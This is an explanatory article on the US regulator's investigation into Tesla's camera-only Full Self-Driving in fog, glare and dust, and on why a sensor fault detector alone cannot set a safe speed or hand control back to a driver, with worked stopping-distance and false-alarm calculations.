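On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which vehicles had it. Even if the claim is right, better handling of glare would not let a camera see through fog or dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation for removing radar, which was that vision had become so good that radar made the combined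 signal noisier. This is a reasonable concern when a system can't tell which sensor to discount, but removing radar also removes the sensor that fog affects least.

In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked for technical details and test results on photon counting. It also asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. As of early October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation.

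The crashes show that late warnings happen, but not how often. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the count of nine may be too low. Drives in which the warning worked would not appear in crash reports. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help it estimate a crash rate.

### Acting on a low reliability estimate

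Even a perfect fault detector cannot recover what the sensors missed, such as a pedestrian hidden by glare. A world model can predict the missing information, but it relies on data recorded before the fault, so its prediction won't include someone who has stepped into the road since then.

The detector also doesn't determine what the car should do. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s² and takes half a second to react. To be able to stop within the distance D that it can see, its speed v must satisfy

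0.5v + v²/12 ≤ D

With 30 metres of visibility, the highest safe speed is about 16 m/s (58 km/h). A system that outputs only "camera reliability: 40%" can't set this speed, because it doesn't estimate how far the camera can see.

If the camera goes completely blind, the formula gives a speed of zero, but a car can't stop instantly. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), it needs 52 metres and about four seconds to stop, and it cannot see during that time. Stopping in the lane may also cause a collision from behind, especially in fog. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a policy could pull over, but pulling over requires knowing where the edge of the road is and whether anything is parked there.

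Reacting to every possible fault also causes unnecessary interruptions. A detector that runs ten times per second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 will interrupt the drive about once every 2.8 hours. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the interruptions but delays or suppresses some real warnings.

A car with a supervising driver can hand over control if it warns the driver early enough. At 25 m/s, a warning two seconds before impact leaves 50 metres, which is too little to stop even if the driver brakes at once.
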